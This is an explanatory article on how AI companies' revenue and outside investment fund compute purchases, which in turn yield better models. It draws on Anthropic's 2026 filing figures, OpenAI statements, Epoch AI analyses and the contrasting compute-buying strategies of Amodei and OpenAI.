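# How AI revenue and investment fund the growth of AI compute

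## What the loop is and the terms needed to follow it

Modern AI models run on specialised chips, housed by the tens of thousands in large data centers. The companies that develop the leading models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), need these chips to create new models and to run finished ones for customers. The industry calls the computing power that chips supply "compute" and measures it in chips or in arithmetic operations performed. For more than a decade, models built with more compute have tended to perform better. Better models have also attracted more paying customers, and AI companies have bought more chips with the money from those customers, along with a good deal more from investors who expect further growth.

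The revenue loop is a cycle in which better models earn money, that money and the capital it attracts buy compute, and the compute is used to make better models. If each round pays for a larger one, AI progress could speed up for commercial reasons alone. Progress could also level off, because any part of the cycle can weaken.

### The four steps

The loop runs from capability to revenue, then to spending, then to working compute, and back to capability. Each step has its own measure, and some of these measures are much better than others.

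AI companies first have to sell a better model. Analysts track these sales mostly as a "run rate", which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Both writers work at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the growth of AI.

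Next, the companies turn revenue into orders for compute. This step can be measured by compute budgets, signed contracts and the construction spending of the firms that own the data centers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies often order compute before they earn the revenue meant to pay for it, because one that wants a data center in three years has to sign for it now. Much of this step therefore depends on revenue forecasts and outside funding.

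Before an order becomes working chips, manufacturers have to make them, builders have to finish the halls and a utility has to connect the power. Analysts measure the result in gigawatts of electrical power or in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its performance relative to Nvidia's H100, so a chip that does three times the work of an H100 counts as three. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A company in that position can grow for a while by outbidding other users for existing chips, but the world as a whole has to manufacture more. World capacity has been growing fast, but more slowly than the revenue of the two leading companies. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity at 2.6 times in a year.

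The last step, from compute to capability, is the hardest to measure, since capability has no natural unit. Researchers compare models' scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) with the compute that went into each model. But scores can also change for reasons other than compute. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that a model's score on the public tasks of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model itself, after engineers changed how the software around it kept its earlier reasoning and managed its working context.

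More compute can also raise revenue without a better model, because a company that is short of chips has to limit how much its customers can use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was referring to this when he called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" in a post on his blog (September 2025). This effect speeds up the loop only while customers are waiting for more capacity.

### The research loop

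A second cycle, the research loop, runs alongside the revenue loop. AI systems do research that yields better AI systems, which then do more research, and no customer has to pay for anything. Altman described both loops in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 post. He called AI that helps to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and separately described a "flywheel" in which the economic value of AI drives the building of more infrastructure. The research loop can also support the revenue loop. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped engineers rewrite the software that serves its models, which cut serving costs by 20% and so left more of the company's revenue for other spending. The loops are still distinct, because the revenue loop would continue if humans did all of the research, and the research loop could in principle continue if sales stopped growing.

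### What companies do with compute

Training compute is used to create a model. Inference compute runs the finished model, for customers or inside the company. Experiment compute, which outsiders tend to forget, is used for research trials: testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial data, and training models that the company never releases.

Experiments take most of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Denain and Wu found the same pattern in the stock market filings of two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs took about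 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but the figures suggest that when the revenue loop brings in more money, most of the amount that goes to research pays for experiments. The next model may not be larger even if the budget grows. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, in a year when the company's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

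Price-performance is the amount of compute that a dollar of hardware buys. Denain and Wu's method for pricing a training run uses a reference chip that can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose the chip achieves a quarter of that and rents for $2 an hour, both within the ranges they assume. It performs about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a dollar buys roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and a training run of 10²⁴ operations costs a little over $2 million. A new chip that works twice as fast for the same rent would double price-performance and halve the cost of the run.

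Software progress, a different source of savings, is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a certain score takes 100 units of compute this year and 50 next year, software has become twice as efficient. The 20% cut in OpenAI's serving costs is a modest real example in inference, since the same budget then does 1.25 times the work. Prices are a poor guide to software progress. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, by 80% in a single day in July 2026, but this doesn't show that the model needed 80% less compute than the day before.

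Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company's stock of chips grows 2.6 times in a year and its software becomes twice as efficient, its effective compute grows 5.2 times. The revenue loop increases effective compute mainly by funding chip purchases, while the research loop could increase it through more efficient software, even with no new chips.

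### Revenue, profit and capital expenditure

A company's run rate is typically its latest month's revenue times twelve, as the programmer Willison (2026) explains. Revenue of $1 billion in December gives a run rate of $12 billion, regardless of revenue in earlier months. The run rate of a fast-growing company is therefore far above its revenue for the past year. Anthropic announced a run rate of about $9 billion for the end of 2025, but its actual revenue for that year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Both figures are right, but only the lower one measures how much the company had to spend over the year.

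Neither figure is profit. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, well over its revenue, and made an operating loss of more than $8 billion. By the third quarter of 2026 it was close to breaking even on that measure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. Net profit or loss, the bottom line of the accounts, can be very misleading here. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had risen in value along with the company. The business generated $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months.

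The loop can work even when a company makes little or no profit. A company that spends all its revenue on renting chips reports no profit, but all of that revenue is funding compute. Losses matter when outsiders have to cover them, because the loop then depends on their willingness to keep funding the company as well as on customers.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as chips and buildings. If a firm buys $10 billion of equipment that will last five years, it records $10 billion of capex at once but subtracts only about $2 billion a year from its profits. Profits can therefore look healthy for some time after heavy spending begins. The equipment's owner records the capex, even though another company often uses the equipment. Anthropic's capex in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully,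 2026). Its compute costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, but it rented nearly all of that compute. Much of the corresponding capex was recorded by the hyperscalers, the few companies that own most of the world's large cloud data centers. Their capex has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026).

### Where the idea was stated

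The best-known argument that the loop can keep going is Altman's *Three Observations* (9 February 2025). The first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. The third is that the social and economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence increases linearly. Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

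Taken alone, the first observation is a reason for investment to stop. If intelligence follows the logarithm of resources, each equal step up costs ten times as much as the last. Suppose each step multiplied the model's value by five. Spending would go 1, 10, 100, 1,000 while value went 1, 5, 25, 125, and investors would eventually refuse to pay for another step. Value would have to grow tenfold at each step just to keep pace with spending. Altman's third observation is, in effect, that the multiplier itself keeps rising, say from five to ten to twenty. Value then goes 1, 5, 50, 1,000, which matches spending by the third step and exceeds it on the next.

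So the conclusion rests on the third observation, which Altman asserts without evidence. He supports the first with scaling laws, the measured regularities that link a model's performance to the resources put into it. He supports the second with a 150-fold fall in the price per token (a token is a fragment of text, the unit in which companies sell AI output) between early 2023 and mid-2024. The value of AI to society also differs from the revenue of the company that sells it. If competition cuts prices tenfold in a year, revenue grows only if use grows more than tenfold, and the essay's phrase "much more use" is too vague to show whether it will. Altman doesn't address whether factories could make enough chips, and power grids could run them, if investment grew exponentially. But he does state clearly what would have to be true for the loop to continue.

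OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the mechanism in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, published in January 2026: "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." She and Altman both had an interest in persuading investors that spending on compute pays for itself. Researchers You and Bye at Epoch AI, which sells no models, described the same cycle in August 2026 and called it the "compute feedback loop". They treat it as one reason to watch AI revenue closely, and leave open how long the growth will last.

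### Why it matters which loop drives progress

If the revenue loop causes a sharp speedup in AI progress, people outside the companies will be able to see it coming, because sales appear in quarterly accounts and data centers are hard to hide. The loop also depends on millions of willing customers and on chip factories, builders and power companies. Any of them can delay it, and so can a government. It can't outpace construction for long, and Friar wrote that securing compute takes commitments "made years in advance".

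A research loop inside a single laboratory would face fewer of these constraints. It could run for some time on chips the company already has, and if the company kept the resulting models to itself, they would not show up in sales figures. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare three ways AI could speed up its own development: by improving software, chip designs, or chip production. Software has the shortest delays because a new round requires only training new models. Chip production has the longest because it requires new factories. They expect that runaway progress in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while progress that also needed chips and factories would spread it across many industries and countries.

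The leading companies are pursuing both loops at once. In its amended stock market filing of November 2026, Anthropic reports the quarterly revenue given above and warns, in a passage Rijo quotes, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the first version of the filing closely, took the research loop to be the company's business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve that loop.

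## How better models turn into revenue

Sales are now the best-documented part of the loop. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, which required it to publish its accounts, and it added its third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI has not yet published a filing, so its figures come from company statements and people who speak to reporters.

### Revenue from 2023 to late 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, and $386 million in 2024 (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). Revenue rose almost twelvefold in 2025. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025.

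OpenAI had a head start. Friar puts its run rate at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, and You and Bye put it above $40 billion by August 2026. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it at almost $70 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The two reports therefore differ by almost $20 billion for the end of September, most likely because they count sales through cloud platforms differently.

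Many businesses buy AI models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep part of the payment. If a customer spends a dollar this way and the platform passes on 20 cents, OpenAI's method records 20 cents of revenue, while Anthropic's records the whole dollar and treats the platform's 80 cents as a cost. You and Bye point out that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, and any combined total mixes the two methods. The difference matters less for the loop than for comparing the two companies, because the platform's share goes to firms that are themselves buying chips.

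The table gives run rates in billions of dollars. The combined figures up to August come from You and Bye. The last row adds Landymore's figure for OpenAI to an end-of-October estimate for Anthropic from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Some rows don't add up exactly because the sources round their figures.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Combined growth since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
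|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2 | about 0.1 | 2.1 | |
| Start of 2025 | 6 | 1 | 6.5 | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | over 20 | 9 | 30 | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 | 7.5× |
| October–November 2026 | 50 | 80 | 130 | about 2× |

The final growth rate is rough because it rests on an outside estimate and on figures from different months. With Mills's higher number for OpenAI, it would be more than 3×, still a marked slowdown. In August, You and Bye had seen signs of a slowdown. Combined revenue had nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then taken about four months to double again.

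These two companies account for most of the market. The research newsletter Exponential View, which You and Bye cite, estimated the revenue of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. You and Bye found no other dedicated model developer with a run rate above $1 billion.

### New capability and wider use

You and Bye attribute this growth to progress and diffusion. Progress raises revenue when customers pay for work that earlier models couldn't do. Diffusion raises revenue when more people start using abilities that models already have, as employers approve the tools and workers learn to use them. Diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat once most of the likely users have adopted the technology. The distinction matters for the loop because revenue from diffusion would keep growing for a while even if models stopped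 improving, but would eventually level off.

If better models are driving sales, revenue should jump soon after an important release, existing customers should spend more, and spending should shift between companies as one model overtakes another. Diffusion alone should produce a steady rise in the number of customers and a growth rate that declines over the years.

Anthropic's filing includes net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year earlier. Rijo gives it as approximately 900% at the end of September 2026, so these customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Total quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold over the same year. If the measure held for all customers, nearly three quarters of Anthropic's revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier, so new customers can't explain most of the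 growth. Diffusion among existing customers still might, because a bank that extends Claude from 1,000 programmers to 9,000 raises its spending about ninefold without any change in the model.

Shifts in revenue between Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence that progress in models raises revenue. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter to its models being weaker relative to the competition, as users disliked several Opus releases and OpenAI's Astra model impressed them. Mills reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled in that quarter. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2, which disappointed customers, and its sales stalled mainly for that reason, according to people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. So a company's revenue responds within months to the quality of its models, at least those it sells. These episodes are weaker evidence about the industry as a whole,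 since one company may have gained what the other lost.

### ChatGPT and coding agents as thresholds

Revenue can rise abruptly when models cross a capability threshold, becoming good enough at some kind of work for many people to pay for them. ChatGPT was the first clear case. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 was a niche product, and the company earned $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT. With ChatGPT and then GPT-4, its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in 2023, a more than tenfold rise. Growth slowed to threefold in 2024.

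You and Bye place a second threshold around when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025. By then, models had become good enough to work as coding agents, which write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. The revenue run rate of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, calls Claude Code "the biggest catalyst" of the company's growth.

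The quarterly accounts show the change more clearly than the sales of any single product. Most of the figures below come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Rijo. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus the first three quarters.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue ($ million) | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 376 | |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 76% |
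| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing through 2025, as it would if adoption were nearing saturation. It rose sharply in the two quarters after Opus 4.5 was released, then fell back almost exactly to its earlier pace. That pace is still very fast: 47% a quarter, or about 4.6 times a year. OpenAI's growth had followed much the same pattern after it released ChatGPT.

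The timing doesn't rule out other causes, such as better sales teams or more available chips. But Anthropic's rival OpenAI also saw demand for its coding agent, Codex, which four million developers a week were using by the spring of 2026.

Thresholds also make revenue hard to forecast. Early in 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated past growth and found that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. It called the method aggressive and noted that Anthropic's growth might already have slowed, from tenfold to sevenfold a year. Anthropic's run rate then rose sevenfold in seven months. A trend measured between two thresholds doesn't show when the next one will come. You and Bye leave open how many remain, but suggest that the next could be agents able to take on large projects, or office work well beyond coding.

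### Does compute bring in revenue?

More compute, as well as better models, could have raised OpenAI's sales. Friar argues that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute". OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute and a revenue run rate of $2 billion in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, and about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion in 2025. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. Friar adds that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

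The series is consistent with this claim, but also with at least two other explanations. Revenue may have funded the compute, either directly or by persuading investors to pay for it. Or better models may have attracted both customers and investors, so that revenue and compute rose together without either causing the other. Three yearly figures can't distinguish between these explanations, especially when both quantities roughly tripled each year.

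If a shortage of chips limited OpenAI's sales, this was partly because it chose to keep chips for research. Research takes most of a leading developer's compute, about 60% according to reports that the compute researcher Lennart Heim cites in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A company turning customers away could have moved some of those chips to serving them. Friar also concedes that at times "capacity leads usage", and at such times more chips would not have raised sales.

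Anthropic's accounts show that the ratio of compute to revenue can change a lot. According to Parekh's account of the filing, the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. These figures measure spending rather than gigawatts, but no plausible fall in chip prices over 15 months would explain a fivefold change. Customers had become willing to pay far more for what the same amount of compute produced. Compute spending then rose relative to revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or just under 60 cents per dollar of revenue.

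The strongest evidence that supply limited sales comes from 2026. In late March, heavy users of Claude were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of Codex surged. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that OpenAI promised to double its own limits when Anthropic capped usage, presumably to win over Anthropic's frustrated customers.

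But usage limits don't always mean lost revenue. Heim explains that a person who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, while a flat subscription still brings in $20 a month. A company would limit its heaviest subscribers even if it had spare chips. The chip shortage cost Anthropic money only where customers left or would have paid for more use, and the company hasn't published a figure for either.

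Prices also suggest that Anthropic was short of compute. It rented $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and said in its filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Short rentals usually cost more than long ones, so the premium alone doesn't prove a shortage. But Anthropic is unlikely to have bought so much at that price unless it needed more than its long-term contracts supplied. Some of the extra compute may have gone to research, so it is unclear how much of the quarter's $5.4 billion rise in revenue depended on it.

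By November, OpenAI's sales were limited by demand rather than compute. Its compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, but its revenue run rate stayed flat for two months because customers weren't increasing their spending. More chips would probably have done little to raise sales.

### Prices, margins and competition

Falling prices reduce how much revenue better models bring in. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Revenue would otherwise have risen by about $6.0 billion, so lower prices reduced growth by a tenth. This may overstate the loss, because the lower prices probably led some customers to use more.

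Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Revenue grows after a price cut only if the elasticity is above 1. If the price falls tenfold and the elasticity is 1.2, use rises about 16-fold and revenue grows by about 60%. If the elasticity is 0.8, use rises only about sixfold and revenue falls by more than a third.

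Axios observes that AI use has so far grown faster than its costs have fallen, and calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it. This history may overstate the effect of price, because models also improved as they became cheaper, and some of the extra use came from their new abilities.

Price cuts reduce the money left for new compute proportionally more than they reduce revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which leaves 85 cents for research, staff and everything else. If Anthropic had to halve its prices while the serving cost per unit of use stayed the same, usage that now brings in a dollar would bring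 in 50 cents and leave 35. Usage would have to rise to 2.4 times its original level to restore the original surplus. If the serving cost per unit also halved, usage would only have to double.

Anthropic's margin is wide on inference but thin overall. Axios wrote in the spring that AI companies have a structural problem because each new customer raises their costs. Anthropic's costs rose, but its revenue rose much faster, and it now uses far more of its compute budget for research than for serving customers. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its run rate of $50 billion is equivalent to $12.5 billion a quarter, and Landymore reports a $13.5 billion operating loss for its latest quarter. OpenAI was spending more than twice its revenue, and outside capital had to cover the difference.

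Wide margins also attract competitors. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's published margins in mind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices, because any company with suitable chips can sell access to the same model. Several of China's leading developers publish such models. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This figure probably understates their influence, since rivals may have to cut prices to compete with a cheap model that is nearly as good, even if that model earns its developer very little.

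Customers can switch to such alternatives quickly. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, less than it earned in the second quarter alone. A strong new model can therefore raise Anthropic's sales within weeks, and a rival's can lower them just as fast, but Anthropic's commitments to buy compute last for years.

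Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing its limit. Saturation is harder to detect because slower growth in the third quarter could also result from the weaker models and lower prices described above. If sales picked up again after the release of a clearly better coding model, that would be evidence that the market was not yet saturated. Anthropic warns investors that it does not expect revenue to "continue to grow at comparable rates".

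### How long revenue could keep tripling

You and Bye offer a simple calculation of how far the growth could go. The two companies' revenue passed $100 billion a year in August 2026, about a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would grow roughly tenfold every two years and a thousandfold in about six, which would make it as large as the world economy is today.

They call the calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. It is useful because it implies that either growth slows well before 2032 or AI will have transformed the economy by then. Companies and consumers could pay such sums only if AI replaced much of the work they now pay people to do, or greatly increased what the economy produces. Sales of coding tools alone could not bring in that much revenue, so the growth would depend on AI passing further thresholds in other kinds of work.

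The date depends heavily on the growth rate. The same thousandfold increase would take ten years if revenue doubled each year, and about seventeen if it grew 50% a year. The revenue loop could continue at either rate, but each round would fund a smaller increase in compute.

A nearer test comes in August 2027, when the two companies' combined run rate would have to reach about $315 billion to have tripled again. That would require 2.4-fold growth in about nine months, from roughly $130 billion in late 2026. If revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and models are still improving, You and Bye argue, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if its capabilities never advance further.

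## How AI companies decide how much compute to buy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two. AI companies therefore have to predict their sales that far ahead and commit to buying enough compute to meet them. If OpenAI and Anthropic waited until August 2027 to see whether revenue had tripled again, the compute to serve that demand would arrive too late.

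Cloud partners own nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but rental contracts can be hard to get out of. Some of Anthropic's contracts have "take-or-pay" terms, which can require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

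AI companies can plan to spend several times their current annual revenue on compute. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure. Epoch AI uses this plan as a test of whether lenders will finance AI companies based on future revenue.

### Amodei's case for buying less than the forecast

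Amodei expects AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners across many fields, probably within one to three years. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel asked why someone who believed this would not buy as much compute as possible, since such systems would be worth trillions of dollars a year.

Amodei answered that he was much less sure about the revenue than about the technology. Customers take time to adopt new tools, and a drug that an AI system invents still has to go through trials, approval and manufacturing. He thought trillions in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, or conceivably by five.

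Amodei's example starts from Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026, after several years of roughly tenfold growth. If that pace continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion a year of compute starting then, or $5 trillion over five years. Amodei said that if revenue were only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold in each of the two years, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the annual compute bill.

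A company that buys too little compute loses some sales and does less research, but one that buys far too much may not survive. Amodei also doubts that the largest orders would add much capability. If capability follows the logarithm of compute, as Altman claims in *Three Observations*, raising annual compute spending from $300 billion to $1 trillion adds only about half as much capability as a tenfold increase would. Patel objected that this difference matters a great deal if a competitor spends the $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain but replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

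The $800 billion case is so severe because the company committed its entire forecast revenue to compute. Had it committed 60%, it could have paid for its compute and had $200 billion left for other costs. The example is therefore an argument against committing the whole forecast, but it doesn't establish how much less would be safe. Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth, though not for another full tenfold rise. He also said that it could take more risk than some rivals because it had better margins and because business customers were less fickle than consumers. The claim about customers is doubtful, since many of Anthropic's business customers can leave with little or no notice.

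### A worked example

Suppose a company has an annual revenue run rate of $50 billion and expects it to triple by the time new capacity opens. It commits 60% of the forecast $150 billion, or $90 billion a year, to compute. Suppose also that serving customers takes 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, about Anthropic's level in the first half of 2026, and that the rest of the compute goes to research. The table shows amounts in billions of dollars a year.

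| Revenue | Amount | Compute bill | Left for staff and other costs | Compute for customers | Compute for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 150 | 90 | 60 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| Doubles | 100 | 90 | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| Grows by half | 75 | 90 | −15 | 11 | 79 |

If staff and other costs come to $30 billion, the company makes a profit of $30 billion when revenue triples, loses $20 billion when revenue doubles, and loses $45 billion when revenue grows by half.

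The company could survive that last case. If its revenue kept growing by half each year while its costs stayed the same, its loss would fall to $7.5 billion in the second year, and it would be profitable in the third. It would need about $53 billion to cover its losses until then. Anthropic could have covered that in September 2026, when it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. But to keep its costs the same, the company in the example would have to stop adding compute for two years while its rivals bought more.

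Weak sales leave more compute for research, as the last column shows. Amodei made the same point to Patel, explaining that a company chooses its total compute first and demand then determines how much of it goes to customers. A year of weak sales can therefore bring both heavy losses and more research.

The opposite mistake, buying too little compute, raises profit in the short term. If the company had expected revenue only to double and committed $60 billion, and revenue had then tripled, it would have made $30 billion more profit than if it had committed $90 billion. But after serving its customers, it would have had only $37.5 billion of compute left for research, instead of $67.5 billion. Its next model might then be weaker, which would reduce later sales. Amodei told Patel that profit in this industry comes from underestimating demand and losses from overestimating it.

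### OpenAI's case for buying more

OpenAI worries more about the sales it would lose by buying too little compute, which fits Friar's claim that revenue tracks compute. A company that orders too little can't quickly get more when demand surges. The technology writer Tae Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has told investors its larger supply of compute is an advantage over Anthropic. Kim thinks that Altman is increasingly being proved right and that Anthropic will suffer for underestimating demand. Amodei said in December 2025 that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and Kim thinks he was referring to Altman.

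This case depends on how much revenue the extra compute brings in. Friar's figures for 2023 to 2025 come to about $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At those rates, an extra gigawatt would at best cover its own cost, leaving nothing for staff. OpenAI's plan therefore requires each gigawatt to earn more than it did in those years.

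Anthropic's fivefold rise in revenue per dollar of compute shows that this is possible. But the rise came when its models became good enough for customers to pay much more for coding agents, so it is stronger evidence for buying compute for research than for buying it in the hope that customers will come.

A company with too much compute may also be able to rent some of it out. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to deals worth up to $120.5 billion to use chips owned by SpaceX, which has its own AI developer. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the deals run through 2029. Such rental income makes overbuying less dangerous than Amodei's example suggests, at least while compute is scarce. If demand for AI fell short across the industry, many companies would have spare chips at once, and rents would fall when those companies needed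 the income.

### What the two companies have spent

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI still has the larger budget and plans to spend $50 billion in 2026.

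OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of compute in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its compute will have grown 2.5 times a year, a little slower than in the previous two years, when it tripled annually.

Anthropic's quarterly figures show compute spending lagging behind revenue. The amounts for the first two quarters come from Forlini and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third-quarter ratio comes from Sacra.

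| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, while its compute spending rose by about two thirds. In the third quarter, revenue grew only 47% and compute spending rose by about 75%, as Anthropic caught up with demand that had arrived months earlier. It could do so within a quarter only by renting compute on short terms.

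### How each choice had turned out by late 2026

Anthropic had bought too little compute. Amodei told developers in the spring that the company had planned to grow about tenfold in 2026 but was growing at a pace that could make it 80 times as big by the end of the year, according to a *New York Times* report that Parekh quotes. By the end of October its run rate had grown almost ninefold since January, close to the tenfold trend that Amodei had declined to rely on fully.

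The spring trend was a much worse guide. Eighty-fold growth would have raised the run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion by the end of December, but it was about $80 billion at the end of October. A company that ordered compute based on the spring trend would have made the mistake Amodei described to Patel in February.

Part of the cost of Anthropic's caution in buying compute shows up in its accounts. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Nolan attributes the fall largely to expensive short-term compute. Four percentage points of $17 billion in revenue is about $700 million, which a company of Anthropic's size can easily bear. The sales it lost by limiting customers' use could be worth more than that, but they don't appear in the accounts.

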